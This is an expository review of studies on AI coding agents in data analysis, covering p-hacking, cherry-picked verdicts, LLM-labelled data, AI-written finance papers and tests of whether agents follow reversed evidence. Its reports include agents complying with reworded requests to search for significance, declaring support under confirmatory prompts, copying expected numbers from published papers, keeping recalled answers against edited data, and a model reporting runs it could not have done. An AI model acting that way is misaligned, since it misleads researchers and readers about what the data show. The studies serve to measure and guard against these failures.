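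### How often agents find significance in noise

*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) measured how often four leading agents reported effects that didn't exist, using simulated datasets in which every true effect was zero. Asked for "one compelling, defensible finding", the agents reported a significant result in 54% to 98% of runs, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. A single test chosen in advance would give a significant result in 5% of runs. An analyst who ran independent tests on noise and reported the most significant would need about 15 tests to reach 54% and about 41 to reach 88%.

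This is partly because the agents were asked for a finding and were not told there might be none. They sometimes corrected for multiple tests without being told to, but their p-values were still invalid because the agents had chosen which tests to count after looking at the data.

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction based on restarting the agent from scratch. Once the agent has finished, its code runs again on many random subsamples of the data. Some of these give a p-value at least as small as the reported one, and the rest give a larger one. The researcher then restarts the agent on subsamples of both sorts and records how often it chooses the same analysis. If it chooses that analysis more often when the result looks good, the result influenced the choice. The corrected p-value is

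p_corrected = p·a₁ / (p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀)

where p is the reported value, a₁ is how often the agent chooses the analysis on favourable subsamples, and a₀ is how often it does so on the others. Suppose that an agent reports p = 0.02, and that it chooses the same analysis in 60% of favourable replays but only 10% of the others. The numerator is 0.012 and the denominator is 0.012 + 0.098 = 0.11, so the corrected value is about 0.11. Had the agent chosen the analysis equally often in both cases, the value would have stayed at 0.02.

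In simulations, this brought the rate of false findings close to 5%. On real data, the agents behaved inconsistently. With data from David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time. With data on immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

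The method assumes that the agent accurately describes the analysis it ran, an assumption Gunsilius and colleagues call "trust your agent." Anthropic's example of a model that reported runs it could not have carried out is a reason to doubt this, although here a researcher could compare the description with the code. The method also assumes that the user did not revise the prompt after seeing results, so it can't correct for someone who keeps prompting until they get an answer they like. It also takes a lot of computing time, because the agent has to repeat the whole search many times. In some of the experiments, choosing an analysis took up to 157,000 times as long as running it.

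### Asking for a significant result

Users sometimes press AI models directly for a statistically significant result. In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (February 2026), Samuel Asher, Janet Malzahn and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex the data from four political science papers that had reported no effect or almost none. Their eight prompts combined two framings of the research with four increasing levels of pressure for a significant result. They ran each combination of paper, prompt and model ten times, for a total of 640 sessions.

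*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes how both models gave stable estimates under ordinary prompting and refused direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct. They complied when a prompt presented the search for such results as a way of reporting uncertainty. According to the documentation of *p-hacking-skills*, a software tool for simulating such searches, the agents then wrote nested loops over alternative settings and ranked the results by significance. The requested computation was the same in both cases, so the refusals depended on how the user described the task.

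The estimates moved further when the research design left the analyst more choices. In a randomised experiment, the analyst mainly compares the averages of two groups, so there are few alternative analyses to try. Other studies compare cases just above and just below a cutoff, such as candidates who barely won or barely lost. There the analyst has to choose how close to the cutoff a case must be and how much weight to give the nearest cases, and several choices may be defensible.

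The range of estimates across reasonable analyses is useful to know, so refusing the reworded request would not have been ideal either. The tool's documentation recommends that an agent calculate the upper end of that range, label it as the maximum of a search, and report everything the search covered.

In one of its demonstrations, the tool ran 25,920 defensible analyses on simulated data in which the treatment had no effect. Of these, 1,268 (4.9%) were significant, about the share expected from noise, and the best gave p = 0.001. When the tool repeated the entire search on 200 datasets with no effect, it found a result at least as significant as that one 63.7% of the time. That figure is the correct p-value for the search, and a reader who saw only the best analysis instead of the full list could not have guessed it.

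Agents have made it easy to list the results of many alternative analyses, but the list still needs interpreting. A post on Gelman's blog, *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), describes asking Claude Code to reproduce a published study and extend it with a multiverse analysis, which runs many reasonable versions of an analysis. The post raises the question of what a researcher should conclude from the results. If the agent also writes the conclusion, it also decides how to interpret them.

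### From estimates to a verdict

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) separates two parts of an analysis. The design layer covers choices such as which countries to include and which model to fit. The verdict layer is the step from the resulting estimates to a statement about whether the evidence supports the hypothesis.

The experiment used a question that 73 teams of human researchers had already studied with identical data, which was whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, and only 8 of the 72 teams with a recorded verdict concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. Unlike with simulated data, nobody knows whether the true effect is zero, so the human results are the benchmark. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each did the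 task 20 times per prompt.

The agents' designs varied, although *Forking paths in LLMs for data analysis*, another post on Gelman's blog, from 2024, had mentioned a fear that models would just run the most popular analysis. No agent's analysis exactly matched a human one. Claude Code produced about 53 estimates per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a sample of 20 human teams. Most estimates in all three groups were not significantly different from zero.

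A second prompt told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis". This open request to cherry-pick affected almost nothing but the verdicts.

| Agent and prompt | Estimates significantly in favour of the hypothesis | Runs that declared support |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, confirmatory | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
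| Codex, neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, confirmatory | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

A chart of all Claude Code's estimates would therefore have looked much the same under the two prompts, even though the share of runs that concluded the hypothesis was supported rose from 10% to 90%. A milder prompt only told the agent that it believed immigration reduces support. The agents then chose somewhat different countries and models, though no single shift was statistically detectable, and their average estimates barely moved. Claude Code's verdicts that the hypothesis was supported rose from 2 to 5 and Codex's from 3 to 4, which could easily be chance.

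Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to Claude Code no longer writing down a rule for reaching its verdict. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans contained an explicit rule, such as declaring support if at least four of six coefficients were negative and significant. Under the confirmatory prompt, 8 of 20 plans contained one. In runs without a rule, Claude Code declared support in 2 of 9 under the neutral prompt and in at least 10 of 12 under the confirmatory prompt.

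The missing rules can explain only a small part of the increase in verdicts of support. Three more runs lacked a rule than before, and at the old rate of 2 in 9 they would have added less than one such verdict. Since 18 runs in total ended in a verdict of support, at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule must have done so, compared with none of 11 before. Some of those rules were weaker. One run's rule was written after the results showed that 16 of 18 effects pointed in the expected direction, and another run's rule counted p = 0.10 towards support.

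A decision rule is a poor safeguard if the agent writes it under a prompt that asks for one answer. The user can instead write the rule before the run and have a short script apply it to the estimates. Gunsilius and colleagues agree that preregistering the full analysis in the prompt would remove the agent's selection, but they object that it would also remove the flexibility that makes agents useful. Fixing only the decision rule gives up much less flexibility because the agent can still try 50 models, but the agent can also still choose models that satisfy the rule.

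The verdict result comes from one agent and one question, and Codex's verdicts barely changed. Human researchers' verdicts are also only loosely related to their estimates. Across the 73 teams, the share of supportive tests explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions.

An agent may also return an expected answer when nobody asks it to. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) included ten tasks in which missing data or code made it impossible to reproduce a published number. Claude Code and Codex recognised all ten as impossible when they had only the available files. When they also had the published paper, their accuracy fell to 63.3% and 90%, respectively, because they tended to take the expected number from the paper. A researcher who wants an independent check should keep the published result out of the agent's folder.

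### Wrong claims and changes of tone

The same result can be described in many ways that fall between a correct verdict and a false one. Balani and Panda tried to separate changes in a model's factual claims from changes in its tone. They wrote summaries of four invented studies. One had a genuine effect, and another had an apparent effect that failed a robustness check. The other two found no effect, one with a large sample and one with a sample too small to tell whether an effect existed. In four separate instructions, they asked the model for a neutral reading, an honest one, the strongest case that the results mattered, or the harshest possible criticism. The model, which they do not name, answered 30 times for each combination of study and instruction, and another language model graded the 480 answers.

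Each cell below shows the share of answers with a wrong factual claim, followed by the share marked for a shift in tone.

| Study | Neutral | Honest | Seek significance | Harsh criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine effect | 0% / 0% | 0% / 10% | 3% / 47% | 97% / 100% |
| Failed robustness check | 0% / 7% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 13% | 0% / 83% |
| No effect, large sample | 0% / 0% | 0% / 7% | 0% / 90% | 7% / 100% |
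| No effect, small sample | 3% / 3% | 13% / 7% | 100% / 97% | 70% / 100% |

The model never reported a positive finding from the large study with no effect, even when the user asked it to be as persuasive as possible. The 100% for the small study mostly reflects an error other than flattery. Most of those answers declined to claim an effect but called the result a clean null, when 24 observations could not distinguish a true null from an effect the study had missed.

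Requests for harsh criticism did more damage, leading the model to dismiss a genuine effect in 29 of 30 answers by citing weaknesses such as the sample size or the suspicious uniformity of the results. A researcher who asks for a "brutal" review to guard against overconfidence may therefore get objections that would have appeared whatever the data showed and that, by the arithmetic of the earlier bins, are no evidence against the finding.

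The figures for tone are less reliable. An answer should count as a shift in tone alone only if its factual conclusion is right, yet in some cells the grader marked nearly every answer as both a shift in tone alone and factually wrong. When a separate prompt was used to grade whether answers were more positive than the data allowed, only 5 of the 480 were flagged. That is hard to reconcile with a changed tone in 90% of answers to a request for the most positive reading. The factual marks come from the same kind of grader, but Balani and Panda also read the answers and could describe the errors.

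### When the model labels the data

In the examples so far, the data were fixed and the agent chose how to analyse them. In much social science, a language model also produces the data, for example by reading thousands of speeches and labelling each one as hostile or not. The researcher chooses the model and the wording of the prompt, and either choice can change the labels.

Suppose two parties each give 1,000 speeches, exactly 200 of them hostile. A model finds all the hostile speeches but also marks as hostile 2% of the first party's harmless speeches and 7% of the second's, perhaps because the second party uses blunter language. It therefore counts 216 hostile speeches for the first party and 256 for the second. A standard test gives p = 0.035, so the researcher reports a difference that doesn't exist, even though more than 96% of the labels are correct. A different prompt could remove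 the difference by making the errors equally common in both parties, or reverse it by swapping the error rates.

Joachim Baumann, Paul Röttger and colleagues named this problem "LLM hacking" in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025). They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. The conclusions were wrong for about a third of hypotheses with the leading models of the time, and for about half with small models. The errors included false effects, missed effects, and real effects with the wrong sign or a badly wrong size. Larger and more accurate models reduced the risk but did not remove it, and the risk was highest for effects close to the significance threshold.

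This can happen unintentionally, but a researcher can also do it deliberately by trying prompts until one gives the desired result. Reporting that prompt does not reveal the search. As Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, another researcher who runs the same prompt on the same model may get the same answer and mistake it for a successful replication.

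One remedy is to have people label a small part of the data, use those labels to estimate the model's errors, and adjust the result. Baumann and colleagues found human labels valuable for avoiding false effects, but the statistical adjustments tended to reduce false effects while missing more real ones. Researchers who use these adjustments can also still choose among prompts.

### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

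Ordinary preregistration works because the researcher commits to an analysis before the data exist. This fails with a language model because a researcher can privately run the model on the texts, find a prompt that works and then register it. Thomas and colleagues address this by registering the analysis before the model is released, so that nobody can test prompts on it first.

A researcher first chooses the prompt and settings using current models, then registers them along with the statistical test and a rule for which future models will count. The rule is precise enough for an outsider to apply to any new release. When the first eligible model appears, the researcher runs the registered analysis on it and reports that run as the result. Nobody could have tuned the prompt to that model, so a prompt that relies on a quirk of the older models will often fail.

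Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-written. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the right answer was 0%. In the other, models compared food diaries from two consecutive days for 100 people and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer for about half of the people. Thomas and colleagues ran 20 models with 11 combinations of prompt and settings, which gave many chances for a false result. They counted a result as false if at least 3% of reviews were labelled AI-written or at least 53% of answers favoured the second day.

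Thomas and colleagues could follow 23 of the false results on the reviews to the next model, and 17 of them (74%) disappeared there. On the diaries, 32 of 44 (73%) disappeared. They also followed their own advice by registering the experiment on March 25, 2026, six days before the release of Grok 4.20, the first eligible model. Seven combinations had produced a false result on the previous model, and six of them failed to produce it on Grok.

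The diary figures are weaker evidence than they look. A model that answered at random would favour the second day in at least 53 of 100 cases about 31% of the time. The next random model would then miss that threshold about 69% of the time, close to the 73% that the protocol achieved. Thomas and colleagues deliberately set the threshold low to catch small shifts, and note that a result would need to reach 59% to be statistically significant. Only two of the 44 results did, both with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and neither reached 59% on the next model. Blocking chance results is still useful, but the test provides little evidence about whether a strong and deliberate manipulation would survive. On the reviews, newer models also made fewer mistakes of any kind, and none of the last five labelled even 3% of the reviews as AI-written.

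The protocol has only minor drawbacks. A researcher who registered on a random day in the period studied would have waited an average of 14.5 days for the next eligible model. When Thomas and colleagues added genuine effects to the diary data, the next model detected them about as often as a second run of the same model did.

A researcher can still try to beat the protocol by registering the combination that has worked best so far. The protocol blocked at least 60% of false results when researchers did this, and at least half when they also accepted models from only one company. These figures rest on few cases. The protocol does not protect against an error that successive models share, because the new model will repeat it. It also cannot stop someone from registering several prompts separately and publishing only the one that succeeds, unless readers look for the other registrations.

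The new model reads the same diaries as the old one. If those 100 people happened to eat less on the second day, both models would find that chance difference if they were accurate. The protocol guards against fitting a prompt to one model, but detecting whether the conclusion is overfitted to this sample requires diaries from other people.

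## Several theories written for the same data-mined result

A fresh sample can show that a pattern was an accident of the original data, but if the pattern appears again, the sample doesn't show why. This problem is familiar in finance, where company accounts contain thousands of figures that might predict stock returns and economists can usually think of a reason for any that do. Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025), in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, searched company accounts for predictors and had a language model write several complete papers about each one they kept, with a different theory in each.

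### How 31,460 signals became 288 papers

Novy-Marx and Velikov combined figures from Compustat, a database of company accounts, into 31,460 candidate signals. Some were ratios, such as current assets divided by earnings. Others were the one-year change in one item divided by the previous year's value of another. They then removed duplicates, signals that covered too few companies, and signals with less than 30 years of data, which left 17,074.

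To test a signal, they ranked companies by it and compared the later returns of the highest and lowest groups. They required a t-statistic (the average gap in returns divided by its standard error) beyond 1.96 in either direction, the usual threshold of p below 0.05. Each row in the table below adds a requirement to those in the previous rows.

| Requirement | Signals left |
|---|---|
| Significant gap between the top and bottom tenths | 7,102 |
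| Significant gap between the top and bottom fifths | 1,249 |
| Same, with group boundaries set by New York Stock Exchange companies | 808 |
| Same, with larger companies counting for more | 640 |
| Still significant after adjusting for six known factors in returns | 183 |
| Still significant against closely related published predictors | 96 |

If all 17,074 signals were noise, about 854 would pass the first test, so the 7,102 that passed are far more than chance would usually produce. But all six tests use the same historical returns, so passing all of them does not amount to six independent confirmations.

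Many of the surviving signals may also be versions of the same few patterns. The appendix lists 95 signals, one fewer than the text reports, and the published version, Novy-Marx and Velikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, also has 95. Of these, 37 measure the change in a company's common stock and 22 the change in its long-term debt issuance, each divided by a different item.

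GPT-3.5 generated a name for each signal, and these names could make near-duplicates look like separate discoveries. It named the change in common stock divided by receivables "Inventory Adjusted Cash Flow", although the formula contains neither inventory nor cash flow.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote three papers for each signal, 288 in all, in less than a minute each. The prompt called for three paragraphs of economic mechanisms, starting with the strongest statistical finding, and did not include the option of reporting that no mechanism was convincing. Some of the papers cited literature that doesn't exist. According to Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*, the published version used Claude Opus 4.1 and produced four papers for each of the 95 signals, or 380 in all.

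### Three explanations of the same returns

For the later set of papers, Novy-Marx and Velikov prescribed the type of theory for three of the four versions: slow diffusion of information, production-based pricing and consumption-based pricing. They left the fourth open.

GPT-3.5 gave the name "Equity Efficiency" to one of the signals, the change in common stock divided by the previous year's total assets. Suppose that companies with a large increase (issuers) later earn low returns. The table illustrates how each type of theory could explain this. Its wording does not come from the generated papers.

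| Type of theory | Why issuers earn low returns | Detail that could be swapped | Prediction that could separate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow diffusion | Managers sell shares when the price is too high, and investors realise this only gradually | Investors are slow because they are inattentive, or because they are overconfident | Much of the shortfall comes when earnings reports disappoint investors |
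| Production-based | Companies invest more when investors require a low return, and they sell shares to pay for it | The money goes into factories, or into software | The gap disappears between issuers and other companies that invest equally |
| Consumption-based | Issuers' shares hold up when households cut their spending, so investors accept a lower return | The shares hold up because of loyal customers, or because of low debt | Issuers do better than other companies when consumption falls |

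Any of the swaps in the third column would leave the prediction of low returns unchanged, much as a storyteller could replace Demeter with another god and still explain winter. An author could also have used these theories to explain high returns. Under slow diffusion, managers would be selling shares to fund good projects whose value investors recognise only gradually. Under the consumption-based theory, issuers' shares would fall furthest when households cut back, so investors would demand a higher return. An author using the production-based theory would have less freedom, but could argue that issuers had unusually profitable projects.

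The predictions in the last column are harder to adjust, because each is about something other than the average return that prompted the theory. Huang and Ritter (2018) provide some evidence on the first. They found that companies with three equity issues in the previous three years earned 1.25% a month less than companies with none, after controlling for several characteristics. Returns around earnings announcements were also lower after frequent issues, especially of equity. Huang and Ritter interpret the results as consistent with managers successfully timing the market.

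This favours slow diffusion but isn't conclusive. Economists have built production-based models that reproduce many of the facts usually attributed to market timing. The theories can also all be partly true. To choose between them, a study would need to compare issuers with companies that invest equally and track both groups through recessions. The results of those tests can't be inferred from the original finding, so a paper that only reports the finding and adds a theory leaves the choice open.

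### A real pattern can have the wrong theory

These theories matter only if the pattern is real. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2024), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, mined 29,000 accounting ratios for t-statistics above 2 and compared the results with predictors from peer-reviewed papers. In both groups, about half of the predictive power remained after the original sample period. The mined patterns were therefore not all noise, and the published ones, despite their theories, lasted no better on average.

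If a stock earns more because it is risky, it should continue to do so after everyone knows about the pattern, because investors still need to be paid for the risk. A pricing mistake should shrink as traders exploit it. Predictors with a published risk explanation should therefore have lasted longer than the rest, but Chen and colleagues found that they held up worse, and concluded that peer review systematically mislabels mispricing as risk. Novy-Marx and Velikov, describing the same work, say that reviewers also mislabel luck as risk.

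The data for the mined signals end in December 2023, so later returns could serve as a held-out test, but the test would be weak for years. A t-statistic grows with the square root of the number of months, so a signal with a t-statistic of 3 over 30 years should reach only about 0.95 over three years. If the signal has lost half its predictive power, the expected t-statistic is below 0.5. Most real signals would fail such a test, and even a clear pass would not show which of the three theories is right, since all of them predict that issuers will continue to earn low returns.

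Novy-Marx and Velikov regard forming a theory after the fact as a crucial part of science, and give the legend of Newton and the apple as an example. They also acknowledge that referees and editors often require an "economic story" from authors who are not well placed to provide one. They worry, however, about doing this at scale, which they call industrialised HARKing. Their 96 titles alone could add at least 288 citations to Novy-Marx's record and 384 to Velikov's if Google Scholar counted them.

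They recommend disclosing how AI was involved, checking citations automatically and putting more weight on out-of-sample tests. Only one of their proposals directly addresses the choice between theories. They suggest judging an economic story partly by its new testable predictions "beyond the primary findings they were designed to explain". A model can write such predictions as easily as it writes the theory, so the predictions are useful only if somebody tests them.

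### Testing the agent as well as its discoveries

Asking for the theory before the test removes one weakness of these papers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a research agent propose accounting signals, each with an economic rationale, test them on historical data, and revise its ideas. Of 280 proposals, 270 were valid and could be run, and 159 of those gave a significant result in the predicted direction. Testing the signals against one another to find the independent ones left only 38. Roughly six to nine of these also passed a set of modern statistical filters, and two passed every test.

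A language model has probably read a great deal about which accounting figures predicted returns in the same decades, so a success rate of 159 in 270 is less impressive than it would be for someone who had never seen the data. Even a proposal the agent writes before running a test can be fitted to results it learned in training.

Pan, Ding and Giesecke (2026), in *Agentic Empirical Asset Pricing*, argue that researchers should test the whole discovery process. A good backtest can result from a sound method, a favourable period or a bug that leaks future data, and the reported performance looks the same in each case. They set out three requirements:

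- At each historical date, the agent may use only data available by then.
- Researchers must be able to run the entire search again at a series of past dates.
- The main results must come from data that neither the agent nor the repeated runs have touched.

None of the earlier systems they surveyed met the second requirement. Suppose an agent finds a strong signal using data up to 2005. Researchers could repeat its search with data up to 2000, 2010 and 2015, and score each set of discoveries on the years after the cutoff. This would show whether the agent regularly finds signals that last. The replays of Gunsilius and colleagues instead measure whether favourable data influenced the agent's choice of analysis.

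Restricting the data a model is given does not remove what it learned in training. The training data of a model released in 2026 may cover events after 2005, even if the files it is given stop there. Pan and colleagues leave out a fourth requirement on the model's age, arguing that the remaining risk is mild for their task.

Their system also uses a language model to check, line by line, that each formula implements its stated rationale. That check should catch a mismatch like "Inventory Adjusted Cash Flow", but not a false theory that matches its formula. All three theories in the illustration match the same formula.

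### A surge of papers from one health survey

Medicine has had a similar surge of papers, although their authors mostly searched for one association at a time. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) publishes data on the health, diet and blood chemistry of thousands of people. In PLOS Biology in 2025, Tulsi Suchak and colleagues described 341 papers that each linked a single factor in this survey to a single health condition. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to early October.

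An author who picks one factor and one condition can choose from a very large number of pairs. Many authors also used only some of the available years or age groups without giving a clear reason, which multiplies the choices. Suchak and colleagues corrected the results of 28 papers about depression for multiple testing, and only 13 of the 28 associations remained significant. Even this correction was probably too lenient, because it counted only published tests and left out pairs that authors tried and abandoned.

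The evidence that AI caused the surge is circumstantial and rests largely on timing. The count had already risen about eightfold in 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November that year. Paper mills, which sell manuscripts to researchers, could have started the increase with templates and ordinary software, and language models could then have made it faster. The evidence is more direct for the journal *Organization Science*, where submissions rose 42% after ChatGPT's release. Its editors attribute nearly all of the increase to manuscripts written heavily by AI, according to Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*

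### Why a generous judge is a poor filter

With so many papers, journals might want AI to review them too. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models propose and judge hypotheses, using 121,640 recent preprints from biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted each paper's research puzzle, background and hypotheses. A screen removed passages that gave those hypotheses away, and 26 AI systems then proposed their own from the puzzle and background alone.

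The papers' authors then received five of the AI's hypotheses and rated how novel, feasible and likely to be true each one was, and how willing they were to adopt it. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings. The scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own, so the ratings partly reflect taste.

Bao and colleagues separately counted null hypotheses, which state that there is no effect, relationship or difference. Scientists seldom proposed them, and every AI system did so even less often, including those that could search the web. Bao's team, like Bisht's, blames the shortage of null results in published research. A model asked to explain a data-mined signal is therefore unlikely to suggest that the pattern is an accident. The study did not measure how often models reject a hypothesis that someone shows them.

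When models acted as judges, most of their scores fell in the upper middle of the 1-to-9 scale. Encouraging them to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation by only 0.33. No judge's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any measure. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a research system based on o4-mini, all from 2025, so newer models may do better.

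Suppose that 100 of 1,000 theories are sound, and that a lenient judge accepts 95% of the sound ones and 90% of the others. It passes 905 theories, of which 95 (10.5%) are sound, barely more than the original 10%. A judge that accepted 80% of the sound theories and 10% of the others would pass 170, of which 47% would be sound. Rejecting more theories helps only if the judge rejects bad ones at a higher rate than good ones. The harsh critic in Balani and Panda's experiment would also fail, because it rejected good findings along with bad ones.

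High scores can still be useful if their ranking is informative. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o referee papers from the leading finance meetings of 2024, and its overall scores averaged 81.9 out of 100 with a standard deviation of only 2.4. Yet a paper that scored one standard deviation higher was 44% more likely to appear in a top-three finance journal within two years. An editor could therefore ignore the high average and read the highest-ranked papers first.

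That ranking would help less when several theories explain one signal. GPT-4o's and GPT-5's scores for correctness and clarity predicted publication, but their scores for originality and significance did not. Rival papers about one signal share data and statistical results, and the same model wrote them in the same style. If GPT-4o scored the three versions of "Equity Efficiency", it would have little to rank them by except the plausibility of their theories.

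## Answers that stay the same when the data are reversed

Changing the data tests an explanation more directly than judging how plausible it sounds. If an answer comes from a dataset, reversing the relevant pattern there should reverse the answer. An answer is evidence-grounded if it changes when the evidence for it is removed or reversed, but not when only irrelevant details change.

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) ran this test on research agents in biology. Benchmarks for such agents usually supply a question and a dataset, then score the final answer against an official one. A high score may not show that the agent can analyse data, because the agent may remember the published finding or know enough biology to rule out the other options.

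### Keeping, removing and reversing the evidence

The questions came from BAISBench, a benchmark built from published single-cell studies, which record how active each gene is in each cell. Zhang and Li found that 22 of its 193 multiple-choice questions could be answered using a single statistic. They dropped four because the original data did not support the official answer, leaving 18 questions from 13 studies.

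They then made three edited versions of the data for each question:

- A neutral version shuffles the cells and genes and renames the labels, but keeps the evidence intact.
- A removal version takes the evidence away, for example by deleting the gene in question.
- A reversal version makes the data support a different option, for example by swapping the values of two genes.

Zhang and Li preregistered the statistic that would decide each question and recomputed it on every edited file to confirm that the edit had worked. They also had to hide the edits. During development, one agent discovered a swap from a file name left in the header of a compressed file, so they ran every version, including the original, through a program that removes such clues.

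One question about the human hamstring tendon asks which gene "was used to identify endothelial cells", the cells that line blood vessels. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. The statistic is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average activity in all other cells. It is largest for PECAM1, the official answer. The removal version deletes PECAM1, which leaves no way to compute its statistic. The reversal version swaps the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, which makes PAX7 the answer that the data support.

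After the deletion, Claude Opus 5.5 reported that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" but chose PECAM1 anyway as "the only option left", and the benchmark gave this answer full marks. The other three genes are well-known markers of other cell types, so a biologist could make the same choice without measuring anything. Opus also chose PECAM1 in all three of its runs on the swapped data. Across all the agents, 5 of the 16 runs on the swapped data followed the swap and chose PAX7, which scored zero. The other 11 kept PECAM1 and scored full marks.

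The wording weakens this question as a test. Taken literally, the question is about which marker the original researchers used, and no edit to the file can change that.

### Evidence-grounded accuracy

To separate these cases, Zhang and Li define evidence-grounded accuracy as the share of runs that meet three conditions. The agent must give the right answer on the original data. When the evidence is missing, it must change its answer or say that the question can't be decided from the data. When the evidence is reversed, it must switch to the option that the data now support.

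The table applies this to four imagined runs on the endothelial question, each paired with runs on the two edited versions.

| Run | Original data | PECAM1 deleted | PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | PECAM1 | States that the data cannot decide | PAX7 | Evidence-grounded |
| B | PECAM1 | PECAM1, with no warning | PAX7 | Elimination |
| C | PECAM1 | PECAM1, with no warning | PECAM1 | Recall |
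| D | PECAM1 | States that the data cannot decide | PECAM1 | Reacts only to removal |

All four runs are correct on the original data, so ordinary accuracy is 100%, but only run A counts towards evidence-grounded accuracy, which is 25%. Run B analysed the swapped file correctly, but it fails because it gave the same answer, without a warning, when the file contained no measurement of PECAM1. The pattern names describe how the answers behave, so an agent whose answers fit the recall pattern may not have recalled anything.

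The agents were Claude Code with three models, OpenAI's Codex with two, and the biology agent Biomni. None had web access. Claude Code and Codex ran three times on each version with each model.

| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Credit after removal | Followed reversal | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
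| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 56% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 78% | 63% | 35% |

On average, the Claude agents were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% of the time without them, a difference of only 12 percentage points. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. Neutral edits changed their answers 2% of the time, the same rate as running the agent again, so random variation does not explain the other changes.

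The Claude agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit after the evidence was removed. In 35% of these runs they stated that the data could not settle the question, and in most of those they gave the official answer anyway. The question format partly explains this, because an agent that has to choose may as well give its best guess. When Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data, the agents chose it in 57% of removal runs and never on intact data, and their credit fell from 77% to 31%.

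When the evidence is reversed, the data clearly support one of the options, so the format does not justify choosing another. The Claude agents chose the supported option in 61% of runs and kept the official answer in 30%.

Haiku was the least accurate model but had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, though this reversal is not statistically significant. Haiku sometimes changed its answer after a removal without reporting that anything was missing, which accounts for part of its lead. Under a stricter version of the measure that requires this report, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

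### Hiding the names of the genes

An agent might keep the official answer because it can't do the analysis, or because what it already knows overrides the result. To find out which, Zhang and Li took ten questions that name genes and replaced each name with a meaningless code in the data, the question and the options. This left the evidence unchanged, but the agent could no longer rely on facts it remembered about genes such as PECAM1.

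Without data, the Claude agents' accuracy fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance. With data, it fell only from 94% to 91%, so they could do the analysis. They now followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, and their evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%. In most of the remaining failures, the right gene was missing, and agents chose its code by elimination after finding that none of the other three genes fitted.

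Prior knowledge therefore seems to explain much of the failure to follow the data. However, agents followed reversals in 62% of runs on questions they had answered correctly without data and in 57% of runs on the others, although competing knowledge should have made the first figure lower. These two sets of questions may differ in other ways. The experiment with hidden names is better evidence because it compares the same questions with and without the names.

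### Why a single run cannot settle the matter

Zhang and Li give a short argument that carefully reading the agent's log cannot replace this editing. Imagine two agents that produce identical logs on the original tendon data, with the same code, table, explanation and answer, PECAM1. Given the swapped data, the first would answer PAX7, but the second would still answer PECAM1 because its answer doesn't depend on the data.

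A grader who sees only the original run gets the same material from both agents and must give them the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them. Grading more carefully would not help, because the agents differ only in what they would do with data that neither has seen. Turpin and colleagues had to change the prompt for the same reason.

The argument applies to graders who see the log, the answer and the official key. Someone who could trace the model's internal computation might learn more. These graders can't prove how an agent chose its answer, but they can find clues. For example, an agent that writes "the only option left" reveals that it chose by elimination. After a reversal, the Claude agents claimed full support from the data in 84% of the runs where their answer followed the reversal, but in only 13% of the runs where they kept the official answer. A log without such clues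 is less informative, since Opus's work on the original tendon data looked like that of a careful analyst.

Zhang and Li also had language models grade the logs with access to the official answer, and compared the scores of runs that followed the reversed data with those of runs that didn't. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the higher score to the run that followed the data only about 12% of the time, counting ties as half, and the benchmark's own score did so 11% of the time. When the prompt added that matching the official answer was not enough, the judge's figure rose to 83%. The logs evidently contained useful clues that the judge had not used before, but measuring the improvement required the edited data.

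### When distrusting the data is reasonable

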